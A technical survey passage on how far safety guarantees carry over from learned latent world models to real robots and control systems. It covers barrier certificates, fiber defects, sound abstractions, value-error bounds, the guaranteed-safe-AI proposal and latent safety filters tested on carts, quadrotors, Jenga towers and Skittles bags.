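Temperature is a physical example of a hidden quantity. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a test in which a robot with only a colour camera failed to stop wax from overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed.

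### Why the proof needs all three premises

The hidden coordinate in the example is unobservable and unstable, and it can cause unbounded harm. The argument fails if any one of these properties is missing.

If the hidden coordinate is observable, it affects how z moves. With c different from zero, a monitor can calculate it from

x₂ = (dz/dt − u) / c

The calculation divides by c, so a weak influence makes it sensitive to noise. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

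If the hidden coordinate is stable, it stays within limits, but those limits may be too wide to keep the system safe. With a = 1 and the other values unchanged, the hidden coordinate shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, and true safety never drops below 0.95. Mootz and colleagues also simulated the system with b = 1, the visible coordinate fixed at 0.5, and the hidden one starting between −0.5 and 0.8. The visible coordinate then drives the hidden one towards 0.5/a. The latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 for every value of a, but the worst true safety is 0.1 at a = 0.8, 0 at a = 0.5 and −0.5 at a = 0.25. A certificate exists in each case, but its value at z = 0.5 can be no higher than the worst true safety.

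The harm is bounded if true safety levels off as the hidden coordinate grows. Suppose h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂). Because tanh never exceeds 1, h is always at least 0.5 − x₁, so φ(z) = 0.5 − z is a valid certificate. At z = 0, it guarantees a safety value of at least 0.5, even though the hidden coordinate still grows without limit.

Even when a safety filter has access to the full state, its own actions can make the system's internal state grow without bound, whereas the hidden coordinate above grows without any control input. *When are safety filters safe? (2025)* gives conditions under which the internal state stays bounded while a barrier function constrains the system's actions.

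### The cost of an inexact latent model

A latent barrier implies a lower bound on true safety when the hidden quantity stays within limits. Error in the latent model lowers this bound, and so does variation in safety among states that the encoder gives the same latent representation.

Lutkus and colleagues derive the first amount, the margin Lγ/α, as follows. Suppose the controller enforces dφ/dt ≥ −αφ according to the model. If the modelled motion of z is wrong by at most γ, the rate of φ is wrong by at most Lγ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ. The real rate therefore satisfies

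dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

At φ = −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can fall no further.

Two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart illustrate the margin. The full state has six numbers, and a hand-designed encoder keeps three: the two components of the relative position and the heading of the vehicle under control. A disturbance that the latent model omits can change the relative position at a rate of up to 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, which puts the barrier at a distance of 5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, they stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

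This encoder discards half of the state without losing any safety information, because the distance depends only on the relative position. All states with the same encoding are equally safe, and only the model error weakens the guarantee.

For a learned encoder, the same margin can be too large to use. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, measured it for a simulated quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate. Their encoder compresses 16 numbers to 8, and three latent barriers cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and load swing. The controller reserved margins of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09 in these barriers for model error. But the largest error in 547 validation steps near the gate was 2.46, which could lower the barrier values by up to 2.69, 1.64 and 0.76. Wu and colleagues therefore state that their method does not yet achieve a certified transfer to the physical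 system.

Their method did improve safety in simulation. It checks every state that the measurement errors allow, rather than a single estimated state, and uses the lowest barrier value. The quadrotor passed the gate without a collision in all five attempts, compared with one of five when the controller checked only the estimate. Better sensors would shrink the set of states the method must check, but they would not shrink a fiber, because the encoder would still map the same states to the same representation.

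### The fiber defect

Mootz and colleagues account for the variation within a fiber as a separate cost. On each fiber they choose a reference state x_z. The fiber defect D(z) measures how much less safe than the reference state any other reachable state on the same fiber can be:

D(z) = largest value of h(x_z) − h(x)

D without an argument is the largest defect over all reachable fibers. The latent barrier must also not overstate safety at the reference states, so φ(z) ≤ h(x_z). For any reachable state x with representation z, this gives

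h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

The first step is the definition of the defect, and the second uses the condition on the reference states. The last step uses the lower limit on φ from the previous derivation, which requires the system to start where φ is at least −Lγ/α.

For the cart, the reference state is a load with no overhang. Allowing for a full move of 0.1 m, the reference clearance is 0.9 − z, which can serve as φ(z). An overhang can reduce the clearance by up to 0.2 m, so D = 0.2. With wheel slip of 0.01 m per move and α = 0.5, the model-error term is 0.02. The theorem guarantees a clearance of at least −0.22 m.

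Choosing a different reference state changes φ(z) and D but not φ(z) − D. If the reference load has the full overhang of 0.2 m, then φ(z) is 0.7 − z and D is zero, so φ(z) − D is 0.7 − z, as before. This is the smallest clearance of any cart on the fiber. Keeping the defect separate lets a designer bound it from the encoder, the safety function and the reachable states, and so compare encoders before choosing a barrier.

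A floor of −0.22 m is not a safety guarantee, because it allows the load to end up 0.22 m past the surface of the wall. To obtain a guarantee, the designer subtracts the whole margin from the barrier and makes the controller enforce the result:

φ(z) − (Lγ/α + D) ≥ 0

For the cart, this gives 0.68 − z, the barrier that keeps it at or below 0.7 m despite the slip. If a cart at 0.7 m has a full overhang and makes a full move, it just reaches the wall, so the clearance is never negative. In general, model error can lower the shifted barrier no further than −Lγ/α, so the original φ stays at D or above, and h ≥ φ − D is at least zero.

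The shift restricts the controller. With φ = 0.5 and α = 1, the barrier may fall at a rate of at most 0.5 before a shift of 0.3 and at most 0.2 after it. The designer has to check again that the controller can meet the condition, since a vehicle may not be able to brake hard enough at the new boundary. If the margin exceeds the highest value of φ, the shifted barrier is negative everywhere and no state counts as safe.

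The defect D also needs a finite bound. Mootz and colleagues prove one for hidden dynamics that contract, meaning that the gap between any two hidden states shrinks at a rate of at least a. If the hidden part starts no further than V₀ from zero and the visible part pushes it with a strength of at most κ, it never gets further than V₀ + κ/a from zero. Two states on a fiber are then at most twice that distance apart, so D is at most twice that distance times the fastest rate at which h changes along the fiber.

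The resulting bound on D can be loose. In the simulation with a = 0.8, V₀ is 0.8 and κ is 0.5, so the hidden coordinate stays within 1.425 of zero and a fiber is at most 2.85 wide. True safety changes by 0.5 per unit of the hidden coordinate, so the bound on D is 1.425. The actual defect, measured from a reference state with x₂ = 0, is 0.4. The latent barrier is 0.5, so subtracting the actual defect leaves a floor of 0.1, while subtracting the bound leaves a negative floor.

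### The linear case

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show exactly when a finite margin exists. Let

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, z = Cx, h = w · x + constant

A linear system's motion is a sum of modes, patterns that each grow, decay or persist. A direction v is unobservable if Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on are all zero, which means that a displacement along v never affects z, now or later. The system is safety-detectable if

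w · v = 0 for every unobservable direction v along which displacements grow

In words, safety must not depend on any growing mode that the representation never reveals.

If this condition holds, the fiber defect is finite, and every latent barrier that meets the theorem's other conditions transfers with a finite margin. If the condition fails, no continuous certificate exists. The theorem assumes that the starting states and the observable part of the motion are bounded, and that no unobservable mode lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. The nonexistence result also needs a technical condition on the starting states to rule out systems that become ever safer on every path.

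In the two-coordinate example, C = (1, 0) and CA = (0, c). When c = 0, CA is zero, so the direction v = (0, 1) is unobservable. Displacements along v grow when a = −1. Because w = (−1, −0.5), the product w · v is −0.5. The condition therefore fails, which agrees with the direct argument.

The proof of the negative half compares any trajectory with two others that start a small distance from it, in opposite directions along a growing unobservable mode that affects safety. All three produce the same z and receive the same control inputs, so feedback cannot bring them together. As the displacement grows, safety rises without limit on one of the two displaced trajectories and falls without limit on the other. A certificate would have to stay below the lower of these two safety values, which no function that stays finite can do. A controller that remembers the whole history of z would not change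 this, because all three histories are identical.

The condition is an instance of functional detectability, an established idea in control theory. In *Nonlinear Functional Estimation*, Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023) describe it for linear systems as requiring every mode to be stable, observable or irrelevant to the quantity of interest. They extend the idea to nonlinear systems and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a stable estimator of that quantity to exist. Functional detectability is weaker than ordinary detectability, which allows no growing hidden modes. If A and C are known, an engineer can check the condition for a given encoder before training a controller or barrier.

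Modes that neither grow nor decay exponentially need a separate check. A cart that rolls without friction keeps its velocity, so its position grows steadily. If z contains neither the cart's position nor its velocity, the cart can still end up arbitrarily far outside the safe region.

### Training that discards unstable directions

An encoder can lose an unstable direction without any sign of trouble in training. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders that learn by predicting their own next representation. A second training term spreads the representations out, so the encoder cannot make prediction trivial by mapping every input to the same point.

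They prove that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode. The encoder they construct keeps only the stable coordinates. Because these evolve independently of the unstable ones, the latent model predicts them without error, and rescaling gives them the required spread. A controller that receives only this representation cannot stabilise the system, because stabilisation requires ordinary detectability, which this representation lacks.

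Predicting further ahead does not solve the problem. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) proves for linear systems that such encoders can minimise the training loss at any prediction horizon. The paper also simulates a flexible arm with 20 sections and one unstable bending motion around the upright position. A controller based on latent prediction alone let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. When training also required the model to reconstruct the arm's full state over many steps, the controller returned the arm to upright from the same starting position.

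For linear systems, they prove that reconstruction over a long enough horizon preserves what a stabilising controller needs, provided the representation has enough dimensions. A single step may not be enough. Toso and colleagues instead train the model to recover the action sequence from the first and last representations, which prevents the encoder from discarding any direction that the actions can reach. Both papers address stability rather than safety, but the directions they study can also cause an infinite fiber defect.

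### The cartpole experiment

Mootz and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated cartpole, a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track. The track extends 2 m to each side of the centre. True safety is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position, so h is zero at either end of the track.

No certificate exists for the first encoder tested, which keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the control force but not on the cart's position or speed. Two runs began with the same pole angle. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the other it started at 1.5 m, moving at 0.5 m/s. The representations were identical throughout, but the first cart passed one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second passed the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

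They then trained small neural encoders that compress the cartpole's state from four numbers to two. The plain variant learned to predict the motion of its own representation and to imitate an expert controller. The other had an additional training term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the representation. They trained 30 encoders of each kind with matching random seeds and let each encoder's own controller drive the cart. They excluded one plain encoder from the comparison because its cart left the track.

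For each remaining encoder, they built a latent barrier from the position that a linear formula recovers from z, and lowered it until it did not overstate safety at any state in their data. They then estimated the two costs in the theorem. The estimated bound is usable if the barrier's highest value exceeds their sum, which leaves some part of the track where the bound would imply safety. The table gives the results for α = 4:

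| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep the position |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the recovered position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Latent-model error, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Fiber defect, median estimate | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The two groups had overlapping ranges of latent-model error. The average error was higher for the encoders with usable bounds, although that difference was not statistically significant. The groups' estimated fiber defects did not overlap. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to 1.6 m of track, so a plain encoder could give nearly the same representation to a cart at the centre and one close to the end.

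The low defect in the second group is unsurprising, because its additional training term preserved the quantity that determines safety. The more useful finding is that a designer who measured only latent-model error would not have noticed the difference between the groups. Control performance did not reveal it either, because both groups imitated the expert equally well.

The model error still affects how many bounds are usable. It loosens each bound by Lγ/α, which averaged 0.345 for the encoders trained to keep the position. At α = 1 this term is four times as large, about 1.4, which exceeds the barrier's maximum possible value of 1. Only 3 of these 30 encoders had a usable bound at α = 1, compared with 19 at α = 2 and all 30 at α = 8. No plain encoder had a usable bound at any of these rates. For 14 of the 29 plain encoders, the barrier also failed the barrier condition on the learned model,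 so the theorem did not apply to them.

A controller can be safe without a usable bound. All 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track. The excluded plain encoder shows the failure that the theory describes. In the run where its cart left the track, true safety reached zero while the latent barrier was still 0.26.

None of these bounds is a certificate, because Mootz and colleagues estimated the latent-model error and the defect from sampled runs, which can miss the worst case. They took the larger of two estimates of the defect. The first compares visited states whose representations are nearly equal, and the second searches along a fiber for less safe states. Either estimate can be too high or too low. They did not build a filter that enforces the shifted barrier.

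The encoders had information that a robot with a camera lacks. They took the true physical state as input, and their training used true states, their rates of change, and an expert that could observe everything. Their representations had only two dimensions, while world models that learn from images often have far larger ones. Such models also often have a memory of earlier frames, but the theory assumes an encoder that computes z smoothly from the current state alone. Mootz and colleagues leave open the extension to these models and the question of how well a monitor could recover a hidden quantity that affects the representation only slightly.

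## Properties verified on a learned model of the environment

A barrier function tracks one safety score over time, but some requirements are more complex. A delivery robot, for example, has to reach its destination and avoid every obstacle on the way. Model checking proves such requirements by examining every path through a finite model. The physical world is not finite, so researchers learn a simpler model of it, check the property on that model and apply the result to the real system. This is valid only if the model is related to the real system in the right way.

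### What a sound abstraction preserves

Suppose the warehouse cart's controller moves it forward by 0.1 m per step while its position is below 0.5 m, and otherwise keeps it still. A finite model can group the positions into four cells: A from 0 to 0.2 m, B from 0.2 to 0.4 m, C from 0.4 to 0.6 m, and D for everything beyond. The model has a transition between two cells whenever at least one position in the first leads to a position in the second:

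A → A or B, B → B or C, C → C

No path from A leads to D, so a cart that starts in A never gets past 0.6 m.

A property that holds for every path in the model also holds for every real trajectory if the model is a sound abstraction, meaning that each real trajectory has a matching path in the model. This match is formalized as a simulation relation, which requires that whenever a real state x in cell q moves to x′, the model has a transition from q to a cell containing x′. The properties that carry over can be written in linear temporal logic and include avoiding a region, reaching a goal, and having events occur in a required order.

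A property that holds on some path of the model may not hold on any path of the real system. For example, the model has a path that stays in A forever, although the real cart leaves A after at most two moves. Because of that path, a model checker also cannot prove that the cart always reaches C, even though it does. For properties of some path and properties of all paths to both hold in the real system, the model and the real system must be bisimilar, which requires every transition of the model to also be possible from every real state in the cell where the transition starts.

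### Regions and motion in a latent space

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With ten intervals per coordinate, a state of 26 numbers needs 10²⁶ cells. To avoid this, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, divide a two-dimensional latent space into cells. They train the encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the state. The method works without known equations of motion but needs noise-free recordings of the full state before and after each step.

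States with the same representation can move to different representations, so a representation can have several possible successors. A sound abstraction needs a transition to every cell that contains at least one of them.

The learned model also has to represent the unsafe regions and the goal correctly. Reed and colleagues restrict the encoder to convex functions with some further constraints, so that the boundary of an encoded convex region comes from the boundary of the original one. They then encode random points from a region, draw the smallest convex shape around the results, and enlarge it by a margin that depends on the number of points. The enlarged shape contains the whole encoded region with a chosen probability. They make the check stricter by enlarging unsafe regions in this way and shrinking the goal until only real goal states map to it.

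Gaussian process regression predicts the motion and gives an error margin for each prediction. An additional input represents the information that the encoder discarded. The researchers vary this input over its full range to get all the predicted next representations, then widen the resulting range of predictions by the error margin before adding the transitions.

Their theorem states that if a cell meets the requirement in the finite model, every real state that maps to the cell also meets it, with confidence at least 1 − δ. They set δ to 0.00001 and averaged the results over five trials:

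| Numbers in the state | Obstacles | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 99.999% |
| 6 | No | 100% |
| 6 | Yes | 47.3% |
| 26 | Yes | 48.2% |

The largest system is a simulated robot with two position coordinates and 24 distance readings. A neural network steers it past fixed obstacles to a goal. Building the finite model took about 1 hour 44 minutes. Some of the unverified half of the latent space is safe, but one cell near an obstacle contained the starting points of both a successful run and a failed one, so no correct method could have verified that whole cell.

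Checking the six-number system without compression was much less successful. After 51 minutes, a check on a coarse grid had verified only that states already in the goal reach it. In the three-number system, slowly changing coordinates created loops like the one at cell A. The latent space removed these loops by mixing slow and fast coordinates.

The confidence level covers only the random sampling of regions. The error margin on the motion requires a limit on how irregular the true motion is, and in practice that limit may come from samples. Reed and colleagues also assume that they know which states the system can reach in one step and that they have enough data to learn the discarded information. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the confidence level does not apply. Convexity also limits what the encoder can represent, and the method does not yet handle noise.

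### Moving a barrier between two models

A sound abstraction contains every real behaviour. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) uses a looser link between two models, which allows a mismatch and subtracts a margin for it. The designer has a barrier b₁ for a simple model and wants one for a complex model.

A simulation function V(x₁, x₂) measures how badly a simple state x₁ matches a complex state x₂, and a control rule must make V shrink over time. If Π(x₂) is the simple state that best matches x₂, the new barrier is

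b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − m(V(Π(x₂), x₂))

where the margin m grows with the mismatch. The mismatch has to shrink fast enough to make up for the rate at which b₁ may fall. Lutkus and colleagues subtract a fixed margin for model error, whereas this one adapts to the state.

Bousias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor. Their simple model was a point that can accelerate in any direction. The best match is a point with the quadrotor's own position and velocity, so V and the margin are both zero. The quadrotor avoided every obstacle, but the test does not show whether the margin compensates for a mismatch.

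The proof also has a gap, because a barrier function guarantees that at least one command meets the safety condition, but the proof applies the condition to every command. A quadrotor's thrust acts along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and it may not be able to immediately carry out a command that is safe for the point. The quadrotor stays safe as long as the filter finds a command that meets the new condition, but the paper does not prove that one always exists. The equations of both models must also be known. Bousias and colleagues leave it to future work to learn the simulation function from data.

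### Prediction errors that build up

When the environment is partly random, researchers usually describe it as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy chooses the actions. Its value is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the model error γ in the barrier margin. If the only reward is 1 for first entering an unsafe state, the value is a discounted probability of failure.

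Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, learn a latent decision process and bound how far a policy's value in it can be from its value in the real environment:

|Q(s, a) − Q′(E(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

Q(s, a) is the value, in the real environment, of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and Q′ is the corresponding value in the latent model. L_R is the largest error in the predicted reward over all states and actions. L_P is the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next representation, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. K is the Lipschitz constant of the value in the latent space.

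The bound follows from looking one step ahead. Let Δ be the largest possible difference in value. The reward on this step can be wrong by L_R. The error in the next representation can change the value by K L_P, and from the next state onward the two values can again differ by Δ. The last two effects begin one step later, so the discount applies to them:

Δ ≤ L_R + γ K L_P + γΔ

Solving for Δ gives the bound. Suppose L_R = 0.01, L_P = 0.02 and K = 5:

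- At γ = 0.9, the bound is (0.01 + 0.09) / 0.1 = 1.0.
- At γ = 0.99, it is (0.01 + 0.099) / 0.01 = 10.9.

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so both bounds are vacuous for a probability of failure. They can still be useful for ordinary rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the value can reach 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so each bound is about a tenth of the range. Reducing the bound to 0.05 at γ = 0.99 would require an L_P of about 0.0001, even with no reward error.

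Gelada and colleagues also prove that if both errors are zero and the policy's latent value is Lipschitz, states with different values never share a representation. In the counterexample by Mootz and colleagues, the certificate failed even though the latent-model error was zero, but that error measured only motion. If the model also had to predict a reward for being truly safe, that reward would differ between states with the same representation, so the reward error L_R could not be zero.

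### Errors averaged over visited states

Nobody can measure the largest error over all the states of an unknown environment, so Gelada and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses errors averaged over the states the policy visits. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) extends this averaged bound to safety properties and to finite latent models, which standard model checkers can handle. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" into the representation, so safe and unsafe states never have the same representation. The discounted probability of an event then differs between model and environment by at most γL_P / (1 − γ) on average, where L_P is now the average error in the predicted probabilities.

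Estimating L_P directly would require many samples of the next state from each visited state, so they estimate an upper limit on it instead. They run the policy and record the probability that the model gave to each transition that occurred. The estimate is the average of one minus that probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is within ε of the upper limit after

ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. For their settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps. But the bound multiplies any error in the estimate by 99 when γ = 0.99, so determining the bound itself to within 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

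The upper limit can also be far above L_P. If a fair coin flip determines the next state and the model assigns each outcome probability 0.5, the model is exactly right and L_P is zero, but the upper limit is 0.5.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train the latent model to reduce these errors directly. They also train a distilled policy, a copy of the original policy that acts on latent states, and check how likely it is to fail. Failure means entering an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not settling in a safe region in Pendulum. The fourth column applies the 2021 bound to their upper limits on the transition error, with γ = 0.99:

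| Simulated task | Latent states | Transition error (upper limit) | Bound on the difference | Discounted failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Every bound is vacuous, so the low failure probabilities are proved for the latent model but not for the environment. A bound of 0.05 would require a transition error of about 0.0005. Most of the 2021 paper's upper limits on this error were between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these limits bound the difference in value, but their formula multiplies them by γ / (1 − γ).

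Discounting also gives later failures less weight (0.37 for a failure at step 100 when γ = 0.99), so the true probability of failure can be higher than the figure in the last column. The distilled policies recovered the original policies' performance in the real tasks. This is good evidence that the representations keep what the controller needs, but it does not verify the failure probabilities.

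L_P is an average, so it can be small even when the model has large errors in rare states. If the policy visits a state once in 10,000 steps and the model is completely wrong there, this adds only 0.0001 to L_P. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in value between two particular states with the same representation, but that bound is larger by a factor of 1/ξ₁ + 1/ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the shares of time the policy spends in each. If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in each state, the factor is 20,000.

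The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, and only in the environment where the researchers measured the errors. Suppose the model is perfect on one half of a warehouse and wrong on the other. If the policy stays in the first half, the measured average error is zero, but retraining could send the policy into the second half, where that measurement doesn't apply. A worn motor or a wet floor can also make the measurement out of date, because it changes the real transitions but not the model. In either case, someone has to measure the errors again.

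The theory also requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning that the policy keeps returning to the same states with stable long-run frequencies. Simulated tasks satisfy this because they restart after each episode, but a robot that breaks may not return to its earlier states.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this kind of argument for advanced AI systems in general. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three components:

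- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. Where feasible, it must also include more possibilities than can really occur, as a sound abstraction does. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the system's outputs, not their effects.

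Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a learned latent model that nobody has audited is closest to that level. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model fully, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

The main objection is that nobody can build an accurate enough model of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, collecting data about initial conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees would be very difficult. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about proposals that depend on a detailed model of human biology, which it calls "wildly past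 the state of the art".

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They accept that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. But a guarantee can account for uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This answer is valid, but it requires a very accurate model. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. Reaching 99% would require ε to be about 0.00001, and someone would have to justify that number for situations that have not yet occurred.

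They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing because the system needs accurate predictions only for the plans it chooses, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything relevant that could go wrong. People also cannot audit a model hidden in the system's weights.

Their third answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can check explicit assumptions and monitor whether they hold during use. But the resulting guarantee may still be too weak to rely on.

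People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This keeps the proof sound, but a broad set can make the proof useless. For example, if any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car may be provably safe only at walking pace.

In a comment on Dickson's post, a co-author of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* agrees with most of the specific criticisms but reaches different conclusions. They argue that AI systems will become much more mathematically sophisticated over the next decade and that people will face much more powerful adversaries. Better mathematics would help the verifier more than the world model, because a prover cannot supply missing measurements.

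The recent results on learned and simplified models are still far from what the proposal requires. The robot that Reed and colleagues verified moves among fixed obstacles in a simulation, and Bousias and colleagues transferred a barrier between two models with known equations. Neither environment includes people. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is about agents in environments that change. Such changes can invalidate a proof made beforehand, which is one reason to add runtime filters that check each action as the robot operates.

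## Robot safety filters that act on a world model's latent state

A runtime filter can supervise any controller, including a person with a joystick, by replacing actions that look dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter built on a world model. It targets failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

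### How the filter works

The researchers first train a world model on recordings of the robot. Its encoder turns camera images and joint readings into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. People then label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to output negative numbers for the latent states of failures.

The classifier recognises a spill only once it is visible, which is too late. If the robot has already yanked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. The filter therefore needs a safety value V that is negative for every state from which failure is unavoidable:

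V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max V(z′) )

Here z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over all actions the robot could take. The formula comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for finding states that inevitably lead to failure. Suppose ℓ(z) is 0.5, so nothing has gone wrong yet, and the robot can either stop or lower the bag. If these actions lead to states with values of −0.3 and −0.1, V(z) is −0.1 and the spill is unavoidable. If lowering the bag leads to a state with a value of 0.2 instead, V(z) is 0.2 and the robot can still prevent the spill.

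An exact solution is impractical to compute when z consists of hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning. The algorithm tries out actions in the world model and uses the results to improve both V and a backup policy trained to choose the safest action. This training happens entirely in predicted futures, called imagined rollouts, so it causes no real spills.

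The filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but the real-robot experiments used 0.3 to allow for errors.

The filter's encoder, transition model, classifier, V and backup policy are all learned approximations, and none comes with a proof. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances. Even an exact V would guarantee safety only in the futures that the world model predicts.

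### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

The researchers could compare the filter with the exact answer in a simulated driving task, where a car moving at constant speed had to steer around a circular obstacle. The filter received only a picture and the car's heading. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller can avoid the obstacle. The backup policy avoided it from 240 of these, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position.

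The next simulated task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The robot arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a ban on contact would have been the wrong rule. Over 50 starting positions, a red block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, and successful runs rose from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not react until step 28, when they had fallen over.

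A real robot arm then picked up an open bag of Skittles. Its controller had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded these bags well but the transition model could not predict how they would move.

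### Imagined futures that are wrong

A filter can avoid only the failures that its world model predicts. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy demonstrate this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) with a car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When they had the model predict a drive into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on such predictions, called hallucinations, makes V too high, so the filter can let a dangerous action through.

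Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives without right turns, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it.

The state that follows a hallucination looks ordinary, so checking that state alone may reveal nothing unusual. Seo and colleagues check the whole transition instead. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Each network also predicts how random the outcome is, which lets the researchers separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. If the remaining uncertainty u exceeds a limit, they count the transition as a failure by replacing ℓ(z) with

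min( ℓ(z), κ × (limit − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. They then compute V as before, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations in advance. In one driving test, the training data contained no failures at all. The filter based on disagreement identified 95% of the unsafe states, while one that judged only how unusual the predicted state was identified 56%.

In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the earlier one, and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1%. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled it. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the earlier filter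 and 8% with the new one.

Better data can make this remedy unnecessary. In a version of the driving task with 500 random drives in the training data, the two filters were equally accurate. With no random drives, the earlier filter did no better than guessing, while the new one reached a balanced accuracy of 84%.

### Errors without disagreement

The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to a driving simulation, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle.

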